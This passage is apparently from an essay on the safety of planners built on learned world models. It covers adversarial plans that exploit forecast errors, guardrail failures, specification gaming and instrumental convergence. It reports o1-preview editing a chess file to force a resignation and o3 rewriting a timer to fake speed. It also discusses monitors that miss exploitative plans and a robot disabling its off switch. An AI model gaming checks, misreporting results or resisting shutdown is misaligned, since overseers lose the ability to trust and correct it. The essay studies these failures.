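Tian and colleagues then tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Some used a second sampling planner, MPPI, which averages the candidates and gives more weight to those that score better. For each combination, they took the problems solved by the plan from at least one round and counted how many the final plan failed. In seven combinations, which included all three models and both planners, the final plan failed between 14% and 68% of these problems. In the other six, it failed at most 8%. All three combinations that used Push-T were among these six, so the danger depends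 a lot on the task.

The count includes some ordinary turnover. With LeWM on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the final plan failed 16% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved, but the overall success rate fell only from 68% to 64% because later rounds also solved problems that earlier ones had failed. Turnover alone can't explain the 17-point drop on Wall.

The model's outputs barely help identify which plans will fail. A failing plan has a higher predicted cost than a successful one 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, where chance would give 50%. Standard tests for unfamiliar input, applied to the predicted states, reached at most 56% on Wall and 63% on Cube. These tests detect little because the search finds plans whose predicted outcomes look successful. On Cube, 95% of the adversarial plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image is.

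Inspecting an explicit plan is less useful when the plan exploits the world model's errors. A person who checked the plan's predicted end state would see the goal reached.

### Checking a plan against its own forecast

Tian and colleagues' remedy uses the fact that a plan contains both actions and predicted states, which should agree. They trained a small network g to look at two consecutive latent states and estimate the action that led from one to the other. During planning, g examines the predicted states, and the planner pays a penalty when its estimates differ from the planned actions:

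new cost = predicted cost + λ r

r = average over t of ‖g(ŝ[t], ŝ[t+1]) − A[t]‖²

Here ŝ[t] is a predicted state, λ is a weight, and A[t] is the sum of the planned actions between two predictions. The network estimates only the sum because these world models predict one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same state. The researchers call this the round-trip check. It only has to penalize an adversarial plan enough more than a good one to correct the model's mistaken ranking of the two, which doesn't require identifying the adversarial plan.

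The table shows the seven combinations that lost the most problems, with the success rate of the final plan.

| Model, task and planner | Solved, then lost | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall, cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher, cross-entropy | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
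| LeWM, Cube, MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube, cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, cross-entropy | 14% | 71% | 75% |

The check adds at most about 3% to planning time in the two cases the researchers timed, and it doesn't require retraining the world model. It helps least on Reacher, where the actions are forces on an arm's joints and don't simply add up. It can also lower the success rate where there was little to correct. With the JEPA-WM on Push-T, success fell from 67% to 52%.

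In an experiment on Wall, the researchers carried out 50 candidates from a single round and compared their predicted and true costs. At round 10, 85% of a predicted difference between two candidates was real, but at round 20 only 44% was. This share is the ratio V/(V + E), which falls as the candidates become alike. The check largely prevented the fall, and the share at round 20 was then 80%.

They also traced the errors on Wall to the released training data, in which each unit of action moves the agent two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half the change in position that an action causes, and the search found plans with oversized actions that exploit this error. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised its success rate to 82% without the check, and the model lost only 5% of the problems it had solved.

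The study's most dramatic result is therefore partly due to a bookkeeping mistake, which makes it weaker evidence that every world model has such errors. The losses on Reacher and Cube are stronger evidence, because the study reports no such fault there. The dramatic result is still relevant, because real training data contains mistakes too, and the planner found this one even though the model's validation loss looked normal.

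### A second description of the goal

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) reports a similar pattern with LeWM on Push-T. In the example it shows, the predicted cost of the planner's actions fell to 4.40, below the 4.75 predicted for an expert's actions, while the largest planned action grew to 2.32 times the expert's largest.

The planner LEAP requires a plan's predicted outcome to match the goal both as an image and as physical quantities such as positions. A decoder computes these quantities from the predicted latent states. Across four tasks, LEAP succeeded in 94.8% of trials, compared with 77.5% for LeWM's usual planner, and took 0.08 seconds longer per trial.

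Most of the gain seems to come from LEAP's planner, however, rather than from the second description. In a smaller set of trials, LeWM's usual planner averaged 77.0%. LEAP's planner averaged 91.0% with only the original goal-image cost, and 96.5% with the second description added. Unlike the usual planner, it starts from the output of a network that imitates expert actions and improves the plan with gradients. Pham and Bera didn't test those two changes separately. LEAP also needs someone to supply the goal as numbers, which is much harder when the goal is a child's comfort than when it is the placement of a block on a table.

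### The worst action and the average one

A theoretical result explains why a low training error is weak reassurance. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, define regret as how much less likely the chosen plan is to reach the goal than the best possible plan. For a plan of T steps, they prove that

expected regret ≤ 2 T c √(max over a of R(a)),

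where R(a) is the model's training error for action a, and c is a constant that depends on how often different states occur. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

The bound depends on the model's largest error on any single action, whereas training reduces the average error over the recorded actions. If a model has an error of 0.01 on 99 actions and 1 on the hundredth, its average error is about 0.02. The bound uses 1, which makes it about seven times looser than the average would suggest. If the hundredth action is rare in the recordings, training puts little weight on reducing its error.

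The upper bound shows only that good average accuracy can't rule out the planner choosing the worst action, not that the planner will choose it. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of steps. With DINO-WM on Push-T, Cui and colleagues measured success rates of 64.0%, 24.7% and 6.7% at horizons of 25, 50 and 75 steps. This decline fits the theory, although longer tasks are also harder for other reasons. Because the bound averages over starting points and goals, even a small value wouldn't guarantee anything about a particular living room.

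### What the remedies cost

*SAFER*, a 2026 paper on planning for self-driving cars, describes two general approaches to this problem. One is to keep the agent where the model is reliable. The other is to collect data where the model is unreliable, but *SAFER* notes that in driving, this means letting the car fail. In its own method, researchers stage failures offline and experts annotate them. Most other remedies take the first approach, and all of them give up some capability.

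**Ensembles and uncertainty penalties.** On Wall, penalizing disagreement among an ensemble of five predictors raised success from 39% to 61%, a smaller gain than the round-trip check produced. The five predictors presumably learned from the same faulty positions, so they would tend to make the same error rather than disagree.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this weakness with a simulated car that enters a slippery area, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The predictors' outputs continued to agree until the car crashed. Calibration doesn't solve the problem. Seo and colleagues set their disagreement threshold so that most familiar situations pass, but they have no examples of unfamiliar ones, so they can't use calibration to determine how many of those will also pass.

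An agent that avoids unfamiliar actions is less capable, because some of those actions are useful. When Cao and Bansal tested Seo and colleagues' filter on a simulated robot arm under changed conditions, it had the fewest accidents, but the arm often stalled. Their own filter compares each of the world model's forecasts with what the cameras then record, and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. The arm stalled less with this filter, but the filter can react only after the model has been wrong at least once.

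**Short searches and replanning.** The official Wall test avoids most of these failures by stopping each search after 10 rounds and letting the agent plan again. The first plan solved 54% of the problems and the second brought the total to 88%, almost the same as with the round-trip check. Replanning works here because the agent can walk back from a wrong turn, but replanning can't undo an injury. A shorter planning horizon also reduces the build-up of errors, but it makes the planner miss later harms, as with the car that looked only one second ahead.

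The simplest way to keep plans near the training data is to limit each action to the range in the recordings. On Wall this raised success to 52%. On Cube it lowered success from 64% to 61% and left the rate of lost problems at 16%, because most of the adversarial plans there combine ordinary actions in an order that the model mispredicts. Starting from imitated expert plans, as LEAP does, seems to work better, but it requires demonstrations and favours solutions that people have already found.

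Jessica Taylor proposed **quantilization** in 2016 for agents whose objective may be wrong. The agent ranks plans drawn from a trusted source, such as recordings of people, and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best-looking plan. No plan then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted source, so the expected harm rises by at most the same factor. If one in a million human coffee runs burns a child, a quantilizer with q = 1% burns a child in at most one run in 10,000. The limit holds even for harms that the world model can't forecast.

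Quantilizing weakens the search. If the quality of plans follows a bell curve, a random pick from the top 1% is on average 2.7 standard deviations better than a typical plan, while the best of 10,000 is on average 3.9 better. The limit also weakens quickly when the agent chooses again at every step, because the factors from each step can multiply. A cross-entropy planner that stopped after one round and picked one of its 30 best candidates at random would be a quantilizer with q = 10%. But it would have no trusted source of plans, because its first candidates are random movements.

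### From missed goals to broken guardrails

Almost all of this evidence concerns failed tasks, so applying it to safety is an inference. Wang and colleagues' survey of world-model safety cites 163 works, and one of the main limitations it lists is that few studies follow an error from a prediction to its consequences.

The inference is strongest where safety and the task conflict. If the safe route also scores best on the task, nothing pushes the search towards errors in the guardrail. But suppose a shortcut past the child scores better, and the planner considers 300 unsafe versions of it. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filter to wrongly accept 2% of unsafe actions. A filter with the same error rate on whole plans would accept about 6 of the 300, and the planner would choose one of those over every safe route. Using a hard constraint instead of a penalty doesn't help, because the constraint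 is applied to the same wrong forecast.

Two experiments test guardrails on planners of this kind more directly. In Kim and colleagues' parking tasks, one version of the LeWM planner incurred a large penalty whenever a network predicted that the vehicle would hit something. It still had collisions or other violations in 36.5% of trials with a car, 41.7% with a tractor and trailer, and 12.5% in a photorealistic car park. The planner had none with the full shield. When the researchers kept the shield's hard checks but stopped widening the predicted paths, violations returned in two of the three settings.

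Forecast errors caused a guardrail to fail, and adding a safety margin prevented this. The experiment doesn't show how much of the error came from searching for plans, because Kim and colleagues didn't compare forecasts for selected plans with forecasts for random ones.

The other experiment gives a more favourable picture of the world model. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, trained JEPAs for a simulated robot that drives to goals among hazards, along with a network that estimates the robot's distance to the nearest hazard. The planner had to keep that distance above a set margin at every predicted step. In the main comparison, between a fifth and a quarter of episodes still ended in a violation, but 93–98% of the violations followed a plan that the model had predicted would break the rule. The planner used these plans because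 it had found nothing better and had no fallback such as stopping.

If searching selects for errors in the guardrail, a larger search should cause more violations without a warning. Younger gave two sampling planners 128 times as many candidates, and unwarned violations rose from 5 to 7 for one and from 6 to 13 for the other, in 720 episodes each. The increases fit the theory, but numbers this small could easily be chance. One likely reason for the weak effect is that a plan only has to satisfy the guardrail, so nothing pushes the search to increase the predicted distance to hazards once it is large enough. The robot's sensors also measured that distance directly, and a household robot could not rely on direct measurements for most of its guardrails.

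Wider margins made the robot safer up to a point. On the easier of two tasks, with Younger's own planner, a margin of half a metre cut the share of episodes with a violation from 57% to 7%, but the robot earned only about a third as much reward as with a margin of 10 centimetres. On the task with more obstacles, violations fell from 37% to 13% with a margin of 10 or 20 centimetres, then rose to 43% at half a metre, because the planner often could not find a plan that kept the robot that far from everything.

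## Writing down what the system should want

Suppose now that the latent state keeps every relevant fact and the world model is never wrong. The robot then reliably achieves the outcomes with the lowest cost, so its behaviour is only as good as the costs it was given. The specification problem is the difficulty of writing an objective whose minimum is what people want. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), introduces it with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food, his water and his daughter.

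LeCun thinks designers will be able to give AI systems good objectives. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he calls it "a very, very strong assumption" that people could be smart enough to build superintelligent systems but not smart enough to give them good objectives. A commenter on *Debate between Yann Le Cunn, Stuart Russell and more*, a forum post about an earlier exchange, objected that people could fail at this without being stupid, since nobody had yet produced such an objective. Another pointed out that nobody had produced the AI either, and that designing its safeguards in advance might be like designing a nuclear reactor without knowing nuclear physics.

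That is a reasonable defence of waiting, but errors in an objective are harder to detect than errors in a world model. A wrong prediction can be checked against the next camera image. With a wrong objective, the planner still computes a low cost, so the error stays hidden until somebody looks at the result and dislikes it.

### Low cost, wrong result

The guardrail in the coffee errand adds a cost whenever hot coffee is within the child's reach. The robot can satisfy it by going round the sofa, but also by shutting the child in a bedroom or waiting until the coffee is cold. In LeCun's 2024 scheme, the task cost scores only the end of the plan, so it doesn't penalize either of the last two options. The designers can add terms for shut doors and delay, but the planner will still search through plans they haven't thought of.

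Learning systems have for years found ways to score well without doing what their designers intended. Clark and Amodei (2016), in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

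In a more recent case, the objective was stated in plain words. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, told language models to win against a powerful chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. In some runs, OpenAI's o1-preview edited the file that stored the position so that the engine was hopelessly behind and resigned. It is arguable whether this broke the instruction, which didn't require a fair game.

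*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists as an open question how close a written objective must be to the right one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a discouraging partial answer. They call two objectives hackable if an agent could change its behaviour in a way that improves one and worsens the other. They proved that if the agent can choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, every pair of objectives is hackable unless the two rank all behaviours identically or one of them scores all behaviours equally. The theorem doesn't establish how much damage the change does or whether a planner would find it, but it does mean that even a slightly wrong objective can mislead.

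### Kindness as a cost term

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applied the problem to LeCun's design in 2023, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes collected everything specific that the 2022 paper says about the intrinsic cost. The part about kindness amounts to a few phrases: the agent should feel good when interacting with humans and when perceiving joy in them, find their praise rewarding, and find their pain unpleasant. (Byrnes also argues that the terms for hunger, pain and curiosity would set the agent against human control.)

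The paper has no procedure for turning these phrases into code, so Byrnes reconstructs one. In his version, developers let the robot flail about and record what its cameras see. They pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are joyful, whether it is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. They combine the ratings into a weighted sum, with a negative weight on pain, and train a network to predict that sum from any frame. They then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

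The AI could strap people into beds and keep them on morphine and heroin drips, and in their delirium they might thank it for leaving the drips on. The first four ratings would then be 10 and the pain rating would be as low as possible, so with equal weights the total would be close to 40. An ordinary family breakfast, where nobody praises the AI much and somebody has a headache, might get 25. Better forecasting makes this problem worse, because the planner can find the high-scoring situation more reliably.

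Byrnes offers this as one edge case among a nearly endless number, not as a forecast, and identifies two places where the scheme has to generalize beyond its data:

- The classifier learned from frames that people labelled, and must score situations unlike any of them. An AI might discover that certain textures in a film push the score absurdly high, and play that film on a loop.
- The critic learned from intrinsic costs the agent has already met, and must judge plans unlike any it has tried. An AI able to invent new technology would have a vast range of such plans, and its search would favour the ones the critic wrongly likes.

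A perfect world model would not remove either failure. The classifier can score a situation wrongly even when the agent perceives it correctly. The planner would still need the critic unless it could simulate every consequence to its end.

One commenter on the reconstruction pointed out that LeCun's cost module receives latent states, not camera frames. Byrnes replied that this might help the classifier generalize but would make labelling harder, because a latent state also reflects how the AI conceives of what it perceives. If someone is physically comfortable but distressed, the right label depends on which aspect the AI is attending to. Another commenter proposed a better objective, predicting how people today would judge an outcome if they were fully informed and not manipulated. Byrnes agreed that the paper's phrases are easy to improve on, and maintained only that nobody has a version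 that gives strong reason for confidence.

The critique therefore applies to a hurried sketch, and LeCun could fairly answer that everything in a position paper is a sketch. Byrnes doesn't think the task is hopeless either. Human brains have something like an intrinsic cost that sometimes yields kindness, and Byrnes guesses that it would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, perhaps a few thousand, to write down. Nobody knows what those lines are, and they may produce a kind person only when combined with a human body and a childhood among other people.

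### A monitor for selfish plans

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Leventov, 2023) defends a design that adds a module called the Altruism Controller. The module keeps statistics on how much of a plan's score usually comes from the social terms and how much from the instrumental ones, such as power and resources. The normal mix depends on the level of planning. Saving energy can dominate when a robot works out how to move its arm, but people's happiness should dominate a plan for the whole day. If the instrumental share is unusually high, the controller makes the agent reconfigure itself and plan again.

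This addresses the worry that selfish drives will outweigh kind ones. It does not protect the people on drips, because that plan gets its excellent score almost entirely from the social terms, and the controller would therefore rate the agent as unusually altruistic.

To address the generalization failures, Leventov suggests adding parts to the critic that check whether plans respect ethics, epistemology, psychology and other disciplines. He concedes that this would need an enormous amount of new science and that the result would not be provably safe, though he says the same of the other practical approaches. In the comments, Byrnes said he had no idea what code to write for this, even if disagreement between people were set aside by counting only one person's opinion of good ethics or good physics.

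Leventov answered three weeks later in *Aligning an H-JEPA agent*. He proposes that a powerful language model draft a plan, then repeatedly criticize and revise it with approved textbooks on subjects such as rationality, ethics and physics in its context. The planner trains on these plans and their explanations until it produces similar ones. The procedure is concrete, but Leventov says it makes LeCun's cost module "entirely unnecessary", and he now calls his own earlier Altruism Controller unprincipled. One of his reasons for dropping the sum of costs is that designers typically give the agent's own destruction an infinite cost, which would prevent it from ever sacrificing itself to save someone.

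The most developed attempt to defend the design against Byrnes's objection drops the explicit objective and assumes a language model that is already well aligned. Leventov thinks the hybrid would be interesting only if such models work but turn out to lack some crucial grounding in sensory experience, a combination he considers rather unlikely.

### What laws depend on

LeCun's comparison of objectives with laws might suggest that a few vague phrases are enough to specify an objective, since laws use many such phrases. A driver must take "reasonable care", for example, and no statute lists every careless act. *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI alignment strategy* describes such standards as a way to fill gaps at "run-time", because neither legislators nor the parties to a contract can foresee every case.

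Common sense and the courts fill in what is left unwritten. LeCun's planner might have some of that common sense, because a world model good enough to predict people would predict what they'd call careless. But that prediction affects the plan only if some cost term uses it. The planner has no court to settle doubtful cases, and a fine wouldn't deter it unless its cost function included fines.

Legal systems also had to learn from failures. Commenters on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a post about LeCun's use of the analogy, cite the East India companies, which seized territory before much corporate law existed. LeCun doesn't always rely on law alone. According to CoinGeek, he told the Financial Times that the solution for highly intelligent systems would be to encode "moral character" in them. That is a sensible addition, but Byrnes says nobody can write it.

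The analogy with law may be more useful as a source of material. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) argues that writers have treated law as an umpire that penalizes badly aligned AI and neglected it as a coach that offers solutions for AI to emulate. Centuries of cases about what counts as reasonable care are far more detailed than a cost term, but a planner needs a component that can read in order to use them.

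### A cost that can read

Language models seemed to ease the specification problem because they can read. A good one told to fetch coffee and mind the baby will plan a route that avoids the child without anyone defining "mind". It learned from a vast amount of text in which people make requests, misunderstand them and complain about the results, and further training taught it to respond helpfully. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* recounts that the interviewer sought out Byrnes after finding that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had become surprisingly capable while still behaving in a friendly and correctable way. Byrnes argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that agents built around a reward function or cost are a different and much harder case.

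A system can recognize the right objective and still pursue a different one. The evaluation group METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, sometimes rewrote the timer so that it always showed a fast result. When asked whether the user intended this, o3 answered no.

That suggests using the planner to search for plans and a language model to evaluate them. The world model predicts the states a plan would lead to, and a decoder describes them in words. The language model takes this description and a written rule and returns the probability that a sensible person would object, which the planner adds to the plan's cost. A description of children locked in bedrooms would presumably get a high probability, even if nobody had written a cost term for doors.

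It would be slow. LeWM's planner considers up to 9,000 action sequences in one search, which would mean 9,000 calls to the language model. Designers would probably train a smaller network to imitate its verdicts, or to predict human ones. The usual method shows people two outcomes, A and B, and fits a cost C so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(C(A) − C(B))).

If A's cost is 2 lower than B's, the model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Such a network is called a reward model when the sign of its output is reversed. Designers can build one without defining kindness, as long as they have people who can recognize it.

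Searching against a learned judge has a known failure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then picked the best of more and more candidate answers according to a small model. The true score followed the curve

true score = d (α − β d),

where d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score rises until d = α / 2β and then falls. Larger reward models and more data postponed the fall. This is the same pattern as with adversarial plans, except that the judge is now mistaken instead of the forecaster, so the assumption of perfect prediction offers no protection.

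Using a language model or a reward model as the guardrail also weakens LeCun's claim of safety "by design, not by fine-tuning", which contrasted a hard-wired guardrail with a trained disposition. Such a guardrail is itself trained, so his objection about the long tail of untrained cases applies to it in full. Developers of language models already use something very similar. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* describes how one model rewards another during training, based on a written constitution. The planner would instead use the guardrail model when it acts.

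That timing has advantages. The judge evaluates every new plan, and engineers can test it separately and replace it without retraining the rest. But each search can also turn up a plan that the judge wrongly rates as good. Freezing the judge, as LeCun's rule of immutability requires, preserves its mistakes. A commenter on Byrnes's critique suggested reading "immutable" as "learning very slowly", with people revising the cost between versions. That seems the only workable reading for a learned cost, though each version's safety would then depend on how well people tested it. In a comment on *We don't tend to imagine humans directly building superintelligence*, Byrnes calls it "hopeless" to expect any reward function for good behaviour to stay reliable up to superintelligence, but a kitchen robot has to meet a much lower standard.

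### Learning the objective by watching

A system can infer what people want from what they do, instead of asking for their judgements. Ng and Russell gave this method, inverse reinforcement learning, its standard form in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning is used to find good behaviour for a given reward, whereas here one looks for a reward that would make the observed behaviour optimal. Many rewards always fit the behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. The algorithm therefore needs further assumptions to choose between candidates.

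Tom Murphy's 2013 game-playing program shows how a badly chosen objective can turn out, even with perfect forecasts. The program searched recordings of a person's play for numbers in the game's memory that tended to go up, and made raising them its objective. It planned by running the game itself as its world model. This worked well on parts of Super Mario Bros. In Tetris it stacked the blocks badly and, just before losing, paused the game and left it paused.

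Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, concludes that a machine should stay uncertain about the objective. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues model this as a game in which a person and a robot share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot keeps a probability for each possible reward and updates it by watching the person and asking questions.

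The coffee example shows why asking the parents first can lower the robot's expected cost. The route across the rug cost 6 + 2u and the route round the sofa cost 10, where u was the weight on keeping coffee away from the child. Suppose the robot thinks the parents' u is equally likely to be 1 or 5. The rug route then costs 12 on average, so without asking, the robot takes the sofa route at 10. If it asks first, it takes the rug route at 8 when u is 1 and the sofa route at 10 when u is 5, which averages 9. Asking lowers the expected cost by 1, so the robot should ask whenever the question itself adds less than that.

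No fixed weight could give the robot this reason to be cautious. But the robot considers only the weights its designers allowed. If those are 1 and 1.5, the rug's cost is 8 or 9 and the parents' answer can't change the decision, so the robot carries the coffee past the child without asking, whatever the parents want. The robot also needs a theory of how people's words and actions reflect their wishes, and that theory has to allow for mistakes, since a parent who often leaves hot drinks near the edge of a table doesn't want them spilled.

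None of this fits easily into a fixed intrinsic cost. Designers would have to hard-wire the procedure for learning the objective and let the learned objective change. LeCun hasn't proposed this. When Manyika suggested to him that search requires an objective, and that nobody may know what the objective is for general intelligence, LeCun responded by describing curiosity, which can guide what a system explores but doesn't specify its goals.

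### Rules about force and rules about people

The problem is much milder for a rule such as "limit force near people". Engineers already write such rules. A 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization, for robots that work beside people, limits the force of sustained contact to 65 newtons on the face and 140 on the chest. Specialists can debate these numbers and check them on a test rig, and a planner can treat them as hard constraints. The limits are for adult workers, so a household robot would need lower ones for a child, which ordinary research could establish.

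Most of the narrow terms in the 2022 paper, such as those for overload and heat, protect the robot. Designers would have to write a separate term for the force the robot exerts on people.

Lying is a harder case than force. Byrnes points out that "negative reward for lying" is in practice the same as "negative reward for getting caught lying" when the reward depends on someone noticing, even though they sound like opposite policies. LeCun's planner could in principle do better, because its cost applies to predicted states inside the agent, whether or not anyone would find out. In a comment on *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes adds that if designers could write the right motivation perfectly as code, they could put it straight into the planner and skip reward training. For lying, designers would still need a formula that distinguishes a lie from a joke, a surprise party and a tactful silence.

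How much narrow rules can cover depends on what else the agent can do. An arm that only moves boxes has few ways to hurt anyone, and limits on force, speed and reach cover most of them. For a household robot, the same limits don't cover hazards such as locked doors and unattended pans. An assistant told to look after someone's elderly mother for a week needs an open-ended objective just to do the job, because looking after her includes noticing that she has stopped eating and not pressing her to eat when she is ill. Premise 1 is a matter of careful engineering for the arm, but the only cost functions anyone knows how to build for the assistant are learned ones.

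## Whether explicit goals lead to seeking power

An assistant with a slightly wrong cost function can do more damage with its client's bank card than without it, so it matters whether its planner will tend to find plans for getting the card. Researchers call the general thesis instrumental convergence: agents with very different goals tend to find the same means useful. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. As an argument that AI is dangerous, it has four steps:

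1. A highly capable agent could have almost any goal.
2. Some means would help with most goals in most situations. They include staying in operation, keeping the same goal, and gaining resources.
3. Capable agents are therefore likely to pursue those means.
4. They will pursue them far enough to take control away from people.

Critics find the second step much easier to accept than the third. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help with most people's aims, yet few people try to become billionaires, because they don't think the money is worth what they would have to give up to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that someone who could use the money may still refuse to rob a bank because they care about other people and the law. The fourth step is an even stronger claim, since most people who want some money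 and influence don't want to rule the world.

### Counting end states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked what most goals would lead an agent to do if it always chose the best possible actions.

Suppose a robot can enter a cupboard that locks behind it or a hallway that leads to three rooms. It will stay wherever it ends up, and only the cost of that place counts. If the costs of the four places are independent draws from one distribution, each place is equally likely to have the lowest cost, so the best plan takes the hallway three times in four. With 99 rooms, it would take the hallway 99 times in 100.

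The theorem doesn't assume that costs are drawn at random. Any four different costs, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four places in 24 possible orders, and in 18 of them the place with the lowest cost is off the hallway. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that when one option leads to a set of end states that contains a copy of the other option's set, at least as many rearrangements of any objective favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Being switched off is usually a single end state, like the cupboard.

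They define an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E averages over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cupboard has a power of 1/2 and the hallway has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three draws.

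With γ = 0, only the next state counts, and the preference for the larger branch disappears. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment where one action leads to more power than another (0.75 against 0.67) but is the best action for only a third of randomly drawn goals. They stress that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, since real agents rarely act optimally or know the full state of the world.

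Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality. Their result covers many decision procedures that people can redirect by changing a parameter, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. Researchers can easily redirect LeCun's planner this way by swapping the goal image to give it a new task.

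### What the counting leaves out

Designers choose objectives deliberately rather than at random. If they give the cupboard a cost of 0 and every room a cost of 5, the robot enters the cupboard, even though most rearrangements of those costs would send it down the hallway. Thorstad gives the example of a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to the list of possible crimes, more rearrangements of this person's values favour crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one.

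Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to write good objectives, but suspect that objectives without harmful incentives to seek power may be hard to find. Their theorem gives a starting guess about whether an agent will seek power, for someone who knows nothing about the agent's objective. Knowing how designers wrote the objective should change that guess.

The count also depends on how finely someone divides the world into states. If the cupboard has ten shelves and the robot can end up on any of them, ten of the 13 end states are in the cupboard, so by the same reasoning the robot ends up there 77% of the time. Thorstad's version replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an agent might count sheep. If the counting argument is sound, designers can lure most agents into Dreamland, and the danger is easy to fix. But a sensible agent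 might treat all of Dreamland as much the same, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

A defender could reply that rooms with a charger, tools and a telephone differ in ways that matter to many goals, whereas shelves don't. That seems right, but the prediction then depends on which goals are plausible, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

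Gallow finds little convergence even if the agent's desires are random. In a single choice between two actions, random desires favour neither. With more options or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping the same desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. None of these is the same as a bias towards survival or resources. In one example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. The bias towards further choices favours roulette. In another, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because gathering them would delay the delivery.

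These results assume that how much an agent desires one possible world is independent of how much it desires any other. Real cost functions violate this assumption. For example, a term for the distance from the mug to the table gives similar scores to all worlds with the mug on the table. Such cost functions may produce more convergence than Gallow found. Gallow has asked critics which distribution of desires they would use instead, a fair and difficult question. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little, because it isn't always possible to rank an agent's options by how much power they bring.

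Turner has since criticized his own theorem. He considers it unrealistic to assume that designers are as likely to write any rearrangement of an objective as the original. He also thinks the theorem misled people about trained networks. Developers use reward to adjust a network during training, but the finished network need not pursue reward.

That second caution has much less force against LeCun's planner, which does choose actions to minimize its cost function. Thorstad's main reason for optimism also applies poorly to the planner, because LeCun proposes to hard-code its objectives. When asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, the language model GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that capable systems may not need anyone to spell out their goals, but grants that objectives could easily go dramatically wrong "if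 they had to be formalized and hard-coded into agents".

### The coffee robot

In 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published an article arguing that people overestimate the risk of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance. They wrote that intelligence does not create that drive "any more than horns do". Their claim is compatible with instrumental convergence, which attributes the danger to goals, not to intelligence alone. The article started an argument on Facebook, which is preserved in the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

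Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the person would otherwise switch it off 1% of the time, pressing the button raises the chance of coffee from 99% to 100%. The best plan therefore includes pressing it, even if the robot has no instinct for survival or dominance.

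LeCun answered that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would leave out safeguard terms, and compared such a robot to a car without brakes. In the example, a penalty for disabling a person would keep the robot from pressing the button if it exceeded 1% of the coffee's value. But the 1% gain is still available to any plan that avoids that penalty. Zador himself described such a plan when he said that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anybody. Russell replied that researchers want to avoid this too.

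LeCun also replied that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that people can add terms to the objective when something goes wrong. He said a machine built only to stop a rogue AI would defeat it if the two had similar computing power. He also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, since otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would seek dominance too. On this view, evolution built the drive for dominance into social species like humans, and engineers can leave it out of machines.

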